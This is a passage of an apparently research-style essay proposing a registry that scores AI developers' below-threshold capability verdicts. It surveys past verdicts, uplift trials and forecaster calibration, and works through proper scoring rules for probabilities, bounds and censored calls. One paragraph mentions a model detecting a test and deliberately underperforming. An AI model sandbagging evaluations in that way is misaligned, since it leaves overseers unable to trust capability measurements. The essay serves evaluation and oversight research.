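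| Anthropic, February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below the AI research threshold | METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the previous model, but still about half of an expert's | Probably |
| Google, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the AI research thresholds | The score rose from about 0.15 to 0.73, still below an expert's | Probably |
| METR, November 2025: OpenAI's models are unlikely to speed up AI researchers tenfold within six months | METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times by autumn 2026 | Probably |
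| Anthropic, February 2026: the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument | Yes, in METR's view |
| Anthropic, August 2026: AI has not yet doubled the pace of its progress | METR found it plausible that it already had; Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold | Unresolved |
| **Reached, or treated as reached** | | |
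| OpenAI, 2025: models' biological and chemical risk is High | Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 seems to meet the definition | Leans yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026: Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra cannot be ruled out | OpenAI's system card put Astra at Critical four weeks later | Borne out |

Meta's case best illustrates why a registry should score the reasoning as well as the verdict. Meta inferred from low scores that the models were not dangerous, but the scores turned out to be a poor measure of what the models could do. Glazunov and Brand, who exposed the error, still agreed that the models weren't yet very useful to attackers or defenders. They pointed out that the code in the tests always contains a security flaw and that the tests make clear where to supply the input. Much of the work in real security research is deciding where to look.

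If a registry recorded only the verdict, Meta would get full marks. But if Meta had also predicted that nobody would get one of these models above 0.3 on the buffer overflow tests within six months, that prediction would have failed within a few months, and readers would have known not to rely on Meta's next set of low scores.

The verdict also soon became outdated. By April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview mostly saturated its benchmarks for finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had switched to testing the model on real software. This doesn't make Meta's 2024 verdict wrong, because it covered only models "in their present states". But anyone who took it as reassurance for the next two years would have been badly misled.

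Anthropic's verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more room for error than the individual tests behind it. If Anthropic had underestimated the model by the same ratio as its predecessor, the true RE-Bench score would have been about 0.58, still well below an expert's. The model came much closer to passing another test, succeeding in 4 of 30 attempts to remove near-duplicate entries from a dataset. Two more successes would have taken it to Anthropic's 20% marker, and slightly better elicitation could have produced them. Even then, the model would have been a long way from the threshold, which required it to automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI development.

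The August 2026 determination is the most likely to have been wrong. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, so an error of 2% would be enough to reverse the verdict, even without a major failure of elicitation. Anthropic's November announcement doesn't settle whether the determination was wrong, because it cited the company's expectations of future models.

### Can a trial test a precaution?

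The table has too few "reached" verdicts to show how often developers are overcautious. OpenAI's verdict on Astra is the easiest to assess because a firmer verdict followed within weeks, although OpenAI made that one too.

For biology, the natural test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Anthropic ran two before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. In one trial, people with only basic internet access averaged 24%, while people who also had a version of the model without safeguards averaged 50%. In the other, whose participants were Anthropic staff, the averages were 27% and 57%.

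Both results show an uplift of about 2.1 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. No participant produced a convincing plan without critical errors. These results support Anthropic's verdict that the model was below the threshold, although scores varied widely and one participant who used the model scored 91%.

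Anthropic also wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards. Three months later, it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The forecast was right about what Anthropic would do, but we can't tell from this whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because the company acted on the possibility that it had.

A similar trial with Opus 4 could help answer that question. An uplift well below 2.8 would suggest that the extra protection was unnecessary. But written plans leave out laboratory skill and access to materials, and Anthropic considers such trials much weaker than real-world ones. A low result also wouldn't make the precaution a mistake, since Anthropic had to decide before it had this evidence. A registry should therefore publish what trials find about precautionary verdicts, but count those verdicts in the error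 rate only if the developer also gave a probability that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Do forecasters also guess low?

Forecasts of AI progress are a separate kind of evidence, because forecasters have to predict models that don't exist yet, while evaluators can test the model they are judging. Still, if well-informed people consistently underestimate future models, evaluators who state how long their verdicts will hold may do the same.

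The 2025 survey of 421 forecasters offers a mixed answer. Some of them gave an 80% range for each question as well as a best guess, so Epoch AI could check how many of the ranges contained the outcome:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
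| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On average, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly what good calibration requires. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, and the share for that benchmark may reflect the earlier figure.) This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because there were only five outcomes. If scores on one benchmark had jumped unexpectedly, most of the ranges for that benchmark would have missed the outcome.

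Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, but two of those were very close to it. If forecasters were equally likely to guess high or low, at least four of five outcomes would be above the median about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a tendency to underestimate AI. It is slightly stronger because this group might have been expected to guess too high. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, and half expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

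The RE-Bench outcome may be an underestimate. It came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. If so, the forecast was too low, even though it looks excellent against this outcome.

Forecasters made larger errors about AI's effects outside the benchmarks, underestimating some and overestimating others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% confidence ranges included the actual figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

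### A forecast that its author gave up on

Cotra came third in that survey but soon abandoned the January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. At the time of the forecast, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra chose a higher number in case progress had sped up.

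In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That was half of the forecast, so the forecast had not yet failed, but ten months remained. If time horizons doubled every seven months, roughly the old trend, they would reach about 32 hours by December. METR had noted in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months. At that rate, they would reach about 88 hours by December, more than twice Cotra's 80th percentile.

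Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and its wide uncertainty could undermine any such projection. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

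It is too early to count this forecast as failed. Cotra predicted a measurement at the end of 2026, and METR has trouble measuring models this capable, so the forecast may never be clearly resolved. Still, the episode shows that a careful forecaster with a good record can set an 80% bound that looks too low after seven weeks. Evaluators make the same kind of forecast when they say that models will stay below a threshold for the next year.

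### Is there a base rate?

Of the six below-threshold calls in the table, five appear to have been right and one, from August 2026, is unresolved. Zero errors in five calls doesn't rule out a high error rate, because evaluators who were wrong 45% of the time would still make five correct calls in a row about 5% of the time. If the August 2026 call proves wrong, the observed error rate will be one in six, or about 17%.

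These numbers don't justify a general base rate. Four of the five calls that appear right are about AI research, and the other is about cybersecurity. None is about biological weapons, where a wrong call could do the most harm and retesting is hardest. Meta's statement also came from a benchmark paper rather than a test against a threshold in a safety framework, so a strict registry would exclude it.

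The number of determinations that could have been wrong is also unknown. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least 15 of its own assessments of AI models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. Some give no clear verdict. For example, METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Developers' system cards contain many more determinations, and most have had no public retest.

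The public cases are a biased sample, and the bias probably works in opposite directions for the two quantities. Known elicitation gaps are likely to be larger than typical ones, because critics have more reason to publicize a retest that raises a score from 5% to 100% than one that raises it from 50% to 52%. Stein-Perlman describes the examples in that post as cherry-picked. They don't justify assuming that every developer's score was too low by a factor of two.

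Wrong verdicts are probably more common than the public cases suggest. To show publicly that a verdict was wrong, someone needs access to the old model, enough money and skill to test it properly, and permission to publish the result. By the time an outsider could show that a model had been over a threshold, the developer may have applied stronger safeguards to its successor, and few people would still be interested in the old verdict.

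Past accuracy may also be a poor guide because models are now closer to the thresholds, so an error too small to change a verdict before could change one now. In early 2025, Anthropic could have underestimated a model's research ability by a factor of 2.4 and still been right that it was below the threshold. The model scored 0.24 on a scale where an expert scores 1, so its true score would have been only 0.58. If a later model scored 0.5 by the same method, the same error would hide a true score of 1.2.

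For now, readers have to estimate the probability that a particular below-threshold call is wrong mainly from how close the model seemed to the threshold and how hard the evaluator tried. Random retests could make the historical record more useful fairly quickly. If testers who would reliably detect an error retested 20 randomly chosen calls and found none wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would fall from 45% to 14%.

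## Which scoring rule suits these judgments?

A registry should use the logarithmic score as its main rule for below-threshold calls and publish the better-known Brier score alongside it. Evaluators will usually make these calls with high confidence, and the Brier score is nearly the same for 97% confidence as for 90%, even when one call in ten proves wrong. Neither score works for upper bounds or ranges, which need their own rules.

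### Why a score has to be proper

Let p be the stated probability that a call is right. Suppose a registry set the penalty at 1 − p for a correct call and p for a wrong one. An evaluator who is 90% sure would expect a penalty of 0.18 by saying 90% but only 0.10 by saying 100%, so the rule would reward claiming certainty.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Both of these rules are strictly proper, and lower scores are better:

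- **Brier score:** (1 − p)² if the call is right, and p² if it is wrong.
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(p) if the call is right, and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong.

To see why the Brier score is proper, let q be the probability the evaluator believes. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The evaluator can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting q minimizes the expected penalty. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). It falls as p rises toward q and climbs once p passes q, so it is also lowest when the evaluator reports q.

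People have adopted improper scoring rules by accident. Seismologists had used a betting-style score to rank earthquake models. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that this score is improper in general and that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are in the contest.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong call made at 100%. Capping the penalty, as the organizers of a US flu-forecasting contest did, makes the score improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Suppose the cap is 6.9, the penalty for a wrong call at 99.9%. An evaluator who is 99.95% sure can then expect a slightly better score by saying 100%, because the penalty for an error is still 6.9 and the penalty for a correct call is slightly smaller.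 A registry can avoid this by refusing any probability above 99.9% and leaving the scores uncapped.

### Twenty calls, two of them wrong

Suppose two evaluators each judge the same 20 models to be below a threshold, and 2 of the 20 calls prove wrong. One evaluator said 97% every time and the other said 90%. Their average scores are:

- **Brier, 97%:** (18 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.97²) ÷ 20 = 0.095
- **Brier, 90%:** (18 × 0.10² + 2 × 0.90²) ÷ 20 = 0.090
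- **Logarithmic, 97%:** (18 × 0.030 + 2 × 3.507) ÷ 20 = 0.378
- **Logarithmic, 90%:** (18 × 0.105 + 2 × 2.303) ÷ 20 = 0.325

The evaluator who said 97% implied an error rate of about one in 33, but the real rate was one in ten. This serious overconfidence makes their Brier score only about 5% worse than if they had said 90%, but it makes their logarithmic score 16% worse.

The Brier penalty for a single error can't exceed 1, so it increases little as confidence rises above 90%. The penalty for a wrong call is 0.81 at 90% confidence, 0.94 at 97% and 0.998 at 99.9%. For the same errors, the logarithmic penalties are 2.3, 3.5 and 6.9.

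Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a starker example with the same error rate. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score than one who always says 25%. On the 20 calls, an evaluator who always claimed certainty would score 0.100 and one who always said 75% would score 0.113, even though two outcomes that the first evaluator had called impossible then happened. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

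That goes too far for a registry. Rulings on dangerous capabilities will sometimes be mistaken, and one mistaken ruling against a 99.9% call would add 6.9 to an evaluator's logarithmic total, more than the 6.5 that the evaluator who said 90% accumulated over all 20 calls. Publishing both scores lets readers see when a bad record comes from a single ruling and look into that ruling.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the logarithmic total also converts into the probability the evaluator gave to the full set of outcomes, if the calls are independent. That probability is about 1 in 1,900 for the evaluator who said 97% and 1 in 670 for the one who said 90%. The outcomes were therefore about 2.9 times as probable under the 90% evaluator's forecasts. With so few calls, this is only weak evidence that the 97% evaluator was overconfident.

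### Telling the cases apart

Neither evaluator indicated which calls were the risky ones, a problem that does not show up in their averages.

A Brier score can be split up to show this. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the standard split, which meteorologists use:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Calculating the parts starts with grouping the calls by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its calls that proved right. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share right and the overall share right. Uncertainty is the overall share right times the overall share wrong, here 0.9 × 0.1, and it reflects how hard the calls were to predict.

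A third evaluator in this example said 98% for 15 of the models and 65% for the other five. Both errors were among those five.

| Stated probability | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% for all 20 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.378 |
| 90% for all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 98% for 15, 65% for 5 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.185 |

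The evaluator who said 90% is perfectly calibrated but not much help to a company deciding which models need extra protection. The third evaluator is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, and both scores reflect that.

The split can mislead when evaluators use many different probabilities. If they say 91%, 93% and 94% once each, every call forms its own group, and the share of correct calls in each group is either 0 or 100%. The evaluator then gets a perfect discrimination score whatever they said. Statisticians have worked on this problem for half a century, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that they agree on what the parts mean but not on exactly how to calculate them. A registry could avoid most of the problem by having evaluators choose from a short list, such as 50%, 65%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.9%.

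### Better than what?

A Brier score of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing what someone with no special knowledge would have scored. Evaluators are therefore usually compared with a simple baseline forecast using a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the evaluator's Brier score to the baseline's. A skill score of zero means the evaluator did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they did worse.

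Skill depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Against a constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25, the evaluator who said 97% has a skill of 62% and looks impressive. Against a constant forecast of 90%, the same evaluator has a skill of −5%, the evaluator who said 90% has zero, and the third evaluator has 32%.

A critic described the community forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, as near chance. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lay between 30% and 70%. That is a good answer to the charge of guessing, but 50% is a very easy baseline to beat for below-threshold calls, most of which will probably prove right.

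The 90% baseline has a different flaw, which is that it relies on hindsight. Nobody knew in advance that exactly 2 of the 20 calls would fail. A registry has to set its baseline before the outcomes are known, and the few public cases so far don't establish a base rate. If the registry had chosen 95%, the baseline would have scored 0.0925, with one evaluator slightly better and the other slightly worse.

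A single fixed percentage also ignores how hard each call was. It takes no skill to say that a small, old model can't automate AI research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events and is only moderately good on the coin tosses gets about 0.10 and appears better. Registries should therefore not rank evaluators who have judged different models by their raw Brier scores.

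Chan's control group would solve much of this. The group would give its own probability for each entry, and the registry would score the evaluator against it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the formula Metaculus uses for such comparisons. The score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. If the control group says 85% and the evaluator says 95%, the evaluator gains 11 points when the call is right and loses 110 when it is wrong, so the evaluator would need to be right about 91% of the time to break even.

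A competent evaluator can have zero skill. If each of the 20 models had a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and no test could reveal which ones were, then the best answer anyone could give was a 90% chance that each model was under it.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Both scores treat underestimates and overestimates of danger alike. An evaluator who says 3% for a model that turns out to be dangerous gets the same penalty as one who says 97% for a model that turns out to be harmless, even though the first mistake is usually much worse for society.

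Chan considers penalizing underestimates of capability more heavily, but warns that this could create strong incentives to overestimate. Suppose a registry multiplies the Brier penalty by five whenever the model turns out to have reached the threshold. An evaluator who believes there is a 10% chance of that would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 36%. With a multiplier of ten, they would report 53%. Readers could no longer tell whether a high estimate reflected real concern about the model or an attempt to avoid the larger penalty.

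Chan suggests two remedies. A regulator could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, so that a high estimate with a vague justification would count for less, or look for evaluators who consistently overestimate. Looking for consistent overestimates is in effect a calibration check and would need a long record. Grading the reasoning seems worth doing anyway, although it depends on graders who can recognize good reasoning about capabilities that nobody has yet seen.

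If evaluators give probabilities, it is simpler to account for one kind of error being worse than the other. Chan's yes-or-no predictions have to reflect that difference in the answer or the penalty, but with probabilities, whoever decides what to do can account for it afterward. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives the standard rule that a decision-maker should act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should apply the safeguards whenever the probability that the model has reached the threshold is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

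Applying that rule to the 20 calls, and counting each false alarm as one unit of cost, gives very different results for the three evaluators:

| Stated probability of being below the threshold | Models given safeguards | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% for all 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| 90% for all 20 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 98% for 15, 65% for 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The 5% gap in Brier scores between the first two evaluators becomes a twofold gap in cost, and no one had a reason to exaggerate to improve their score. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards would still be tempted to say 4% when it believes 6%, and no scoring rule can remove that temptation entirely.

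A registry could also build the losses from wrong decisions into the score and keep it proper. At any one decision threshold, an honest probability leads to the choice with the lowest expected loss, so a score that adds up the losses at many thresholds is also proper, however the thresholds are weighted. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives most weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, and it weights a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%, according to a formula in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for dangerous capabilities, where a small probability can justify action.

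*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adjusts the weights with a two-parameter formula, the beta family. One member of that family makes the worst possible false reassurance cost exactly 19 times as much as the worst possible false alarm. If d is the stated chance that the model has reached the threshold, the penalties are:

- **The model had reached it:** (1 − d)²⁰
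- **It had not:** 1/19 − (20/19)(1 − d)¹⁹ + (1 − d)²⁰

The evaluator who said 97% now averages 0.060, which is 47% higher than the 0.041 average of the evaluator who said 90%. The third evaluator averages 0.010.

This rule's weakness is that the expected penalty barely changes across the higher probabilities an evaluator might report. An evaluator who believes there is a 35% chance of danger would expect a penalty less than a tenth of a percent higher by reporting 100%, so Chan's worry still applies in a milder form. Somebody also has to decide that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and companies, regulators and the public won't agree on that number. If the score leaves out how bad each error is, each of them can apply their own threshold to the same published probability.

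### Calls that are still open

Wrong calls often resolve sooner than right ones. A demonstration can prove a call wrong in the third month, but a call with a two-year horizon can't be confirmed until the two years are up. Suppose a registry opens with 20 such calls and testers overturn two of them in the first year. Scoring only the resolved calls at that point would produce an error rate of 100%, while counting the other 18 as correct would ignore the chance that they are overturned in the second year.

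Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves it by cutting the forecast off where the observations stop and scoring only what remains. This requires each entry to give probabilities for several dates. For example, an evaluator might give a 2% chance that someone will demonstrate the capability within six months, 5% within 12 months and 12% within 24.

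If nobody has demonstrated the capability after 12 months, the logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.95), or 0.05. If nobody demonstrates it in the second year either, the registry adds 0.08, which brings the total to −ln(0.88), or 0.13, the same as if it had scored both years at once. If someone demonstrates the capability in the ninth month, the penalty is −ln(0.03), or 3.5, because the evaluator gave only a 3% probability to a demonstration in the second half of the first year.

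A registry should check any scoring formula it borrows from medicine. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) shows that a widely used version of the Brier score for survival data can become improper when the study ends early or when some patients would never have had the event. The score then favors forecasts that are too pessimistic about survival. Many models will never show the dangerous capability, so in a registry this flaw would favor evaluators who exaggerate the danger.

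Jonkers and colleagues' method also assumes that when observation ends is unrelated to the outcome, given the known facts about a case. This assumption would fail if a developer withdrew a model from testing because of new worries about it. The remaining models would be safer than average, and evaluators' records would look too good. Fixed checking dates and guaranteed access to retired models would help.

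The track record also needs a rule for scoring revised forecasts. Metaculus scores each version of a forecast and weights it by how long it stood. If an evaluator says 95% for the first nine-tenths of the period and 50% for the last tenth, and the call proves wrong, the logarithmic penalty is 2.77, compared with 0.69 if only the final version counted.

### Scoring a bound or a range

METR's November 2025 forecast was a 97.5% upper bound. The simplest way to judge a series of such bounds is to count how often the result stays below them, which should happen 39 times in 40. But an evaluator could achieve that rate by setting 39 absurdly high bounds and one absurdly low one.

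The quantile score prevents this by accounting for the distance between the result and the bound. For a 97.5% upper bound, the penalty is 2 × 0.025 × the distance if the result is below the bound, and 2 × 0.975 × the distance if it is above. Since time horizons grow by multiples, it makes sense to measure distance in doublings. *QuantSightBench* (2026) also takes logarithms when it scores ranges, and notes that the score remains proper.

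Take an invented bound of 16 hours on the time horizon of a company's next model:

| Bound | Measured time horizon | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 1 doubling below | 0.05 |
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 1 doubling above | 1.95 |
| 1,024 hours | 8 hours | 7 doublings below | 0.35 |

A result above the bound is penalized 39 times as heavily as a result the same distance below it. Raising the bound slightly adds a small penalty most of the time and occasionally avoids a large one. These effects balance when the result has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound, so evaluators get the best expected score by reporting the bound they believe has that chance of being exceeded. If the result is 8 hours, an evaluator who set the bound at 1,024 hours to be safe receives seven times the penalty of one who set it at 16, because 1,024 is seven doublings above 8 and 16 is one.

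Bracher and colleagues recommend the interval score for a range with two ends. The score is the width of the range plus, for a 95% range, 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. A range of 4 to 16 hours is two doublings wide, so it scores 2 if the result is 8 hours and 42 if the result is 32 hours, which is one doubling outside the range. Epoch AI's check on the 80% ranges in the 2025 survey would have been more informative with a score like this, because forecasters can always capture more outcomes by giving wider ranges.

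The range has to be about something people will eventually measure. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max described its uncertainty about the model's true time horizon, which nobody can observe. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) assumes that no score can reward honest reporting of such intervals. A registry should instead ask for a range for the next measurement, under a named version of the test.

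### The same forecasts, ranked both ways

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they consider this unavoidable. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports a case where the choice of score reversed the conclusion.

Researchers had language models forecast the course of a strategy game. A model read a report on the state of the game and predicted quantities such as the size of a civilization's treasury many turns later, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each. The researchers calculated a Brier score for a single yes-or-no question drawn from the forecast, such as whether the treasury would grow. They also calculated the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores at every possible cut-off.

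For the four quantities that often declined during a game, the two scores gave opposite results on the same forecasts. Across 28 models, more capable models tended to rank as better forecasters under the single-threshold Brier score (a correlation of +0.50 between general capability and forecasting rank) and as worse ones under the whole-distribution score (−0.50).

The upper end of the forecasts caused this. The stronger models were better at spotting rapid growth and extended it further, so their 90th percentiles were far too high when growth stopped. Scoring a yes-or-no question about whether the treasury would grow did not measure how far off they were. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the crisis, then gave a median about seven million times the eventual figure.

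Merrill and colleagues found that whole-distribution scores also declined as capability rose for COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation. They had chosen those episodes because a boom had ended, but they found the same decline in 1,339 measles seasons not selected this way. They did not find it for influenza, or for artificial data that grew in a straight line before falling.

AI capabilities have been growing exponentially, but the growth could slow, so forecasts of time horizons can have the same problem. If entries covered only whether a model would exceed 20 hours, an evaluator who expected 20,000 hours could get full marks. Scoring the whole distribution would penalize that overestimate, but it can also obscure the error that matters most for safety, which is an upper bound that is too low. Time-horizon entries should therefore include several percentiles, and the registry should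 publish the score for the 97.5% bound separately from the score for the whole forecast. Each entry should name both scores from the start, because one will usually look better and an evaluator could otherwise choose it afterward.

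## How could past errors widen the next evaluator's error bars?

Published error bars usually cover only how much a score might have changed if the evaluator had run the same test again. They leave out the chance that a better tester would have got a higher score from the model. A track record could fill this gap by showing how far earlier scores moved when someone retested the same models.

### What the usual error bars cover

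Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a task. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is the standard 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/50). If the rate were higher, the model would have less than a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator made ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the model tends to pass or fail all ten, the evaluator has closer to five independent trials than fifty. With five trials, the limit would rise to 45%. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two models with tools, had a similar problem with repeated question templates. It therefore also reports results that count each template once, and restricts its conclusions to the setup it tested.

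The 6% limit likewise applies only to the model with those particular prompts, tools and time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the elicitation procedure changes the measured rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. If that chance starts at 25%, and a dangerous model produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, then 520 prompts with no harmful output lower it only to about 20%.

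A failed attack is much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the attack usually works on dangerous models but not on acceptable ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the probability that the model is dangerous from 25% to less than 4%. The failure is no evidence either way if the success rate is 90% for both. More testing also helps little if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms, since every result then depends on the same behavior.

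### When are there enough trials?

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats "the model can't do this" as a claim to test statistically. The evaluator first chooses a success rate that would be worrying. They can then conclude that the capability is absent only if a model with that rate or higher would have been unlikely to score as low as the tested model did.

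Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials to reliably support their claims, even if the claims were true.

If the worrying rate is 5%, an evaluator can never clear a model with 50 trials, because even 50 failures leave an upper limit of about 6% on the model's success rate. The evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, or 299 if the worrying rate is 1%. Even 59 trials are too few to be dependable, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, and the evaluator would then be unable to clear it.

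Testing several capabilities at once requires more trials of each, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The Bonferroni correction, one of those in the paper, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the required number of failures rises from 59 to 104 for each.

Results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another either. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can guarantee something about the rest. They find that the number of tests needed to certify a model across several environments depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

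None of this corrects for poor elicitation. After 5,000 failures with the wrong tools, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate with those tools is below 0.06%. A record of past retests can provide a probabilistic limit on what the model could do with better tools, but not a guaranteed one.

### An example with ten retests

A hypothetical model solves 10 of 50 tasks, scoring 0.20 against a threshold of 0.50. Sampling error gives a 95% range of about 0.10 to 0.34, so it seems safe to judge the model below the threshold.

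Now suppose the registry holds retests of ten randomly chosen earlier models, each with the elicitation budget that the new entry covers. Dividing each model's retest score by its first score gives these ratios:

1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 4.8

The new model would cross the threshold if its ratio were at least 2.5. Two of the ten past ratios were that high, so the simplest estimate of the chance that the call is wrong is 20%. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary case of each kind, so that a short record without errors doesn't imply that errors are impossible. It gives (2 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 25%.

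That number is uncertain. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that the long-run error rate is between 8% and 47%. Still, an evaluator who wanted to record 97% confidence in this call would have to explain why the new model is so unlike the previous ten.

The same ten ratios give very different answers for different first scores:

| First score | Ratio needed to reach 0.50 | Past ratios that high | Chance that the call is wrong |
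|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2 of 10 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 1.67 | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 7 of 10 | 67% |

With only ten cases, the estimate moves in jumps. If the first score is 0.21 instead of 0.20, the ratio of 2.4 is also high enough, and the estimated chance of error rises from 25% to 33%. A registry could smooth the estimate by fitting a curve to the ratios. A log-normal curve, adjusted for the small sample, also gives about 25% for a score of 0.20.

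Ratios don't work when the first score is zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. This is a serious gap, since evaluators often judge a model to be below a threshold because it had no successes at all. Models that first score zero can still improve, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did in Glazunov and Brand's retests. The registry could record these models separately and count how many later crossed a threshold.

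### Borrowing from railway budgets

Planners of public projects have used this kind of correction for two decades, under the name reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) traces it to 1979 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman was once on a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

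The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out how far their costs exceeded the estimates.
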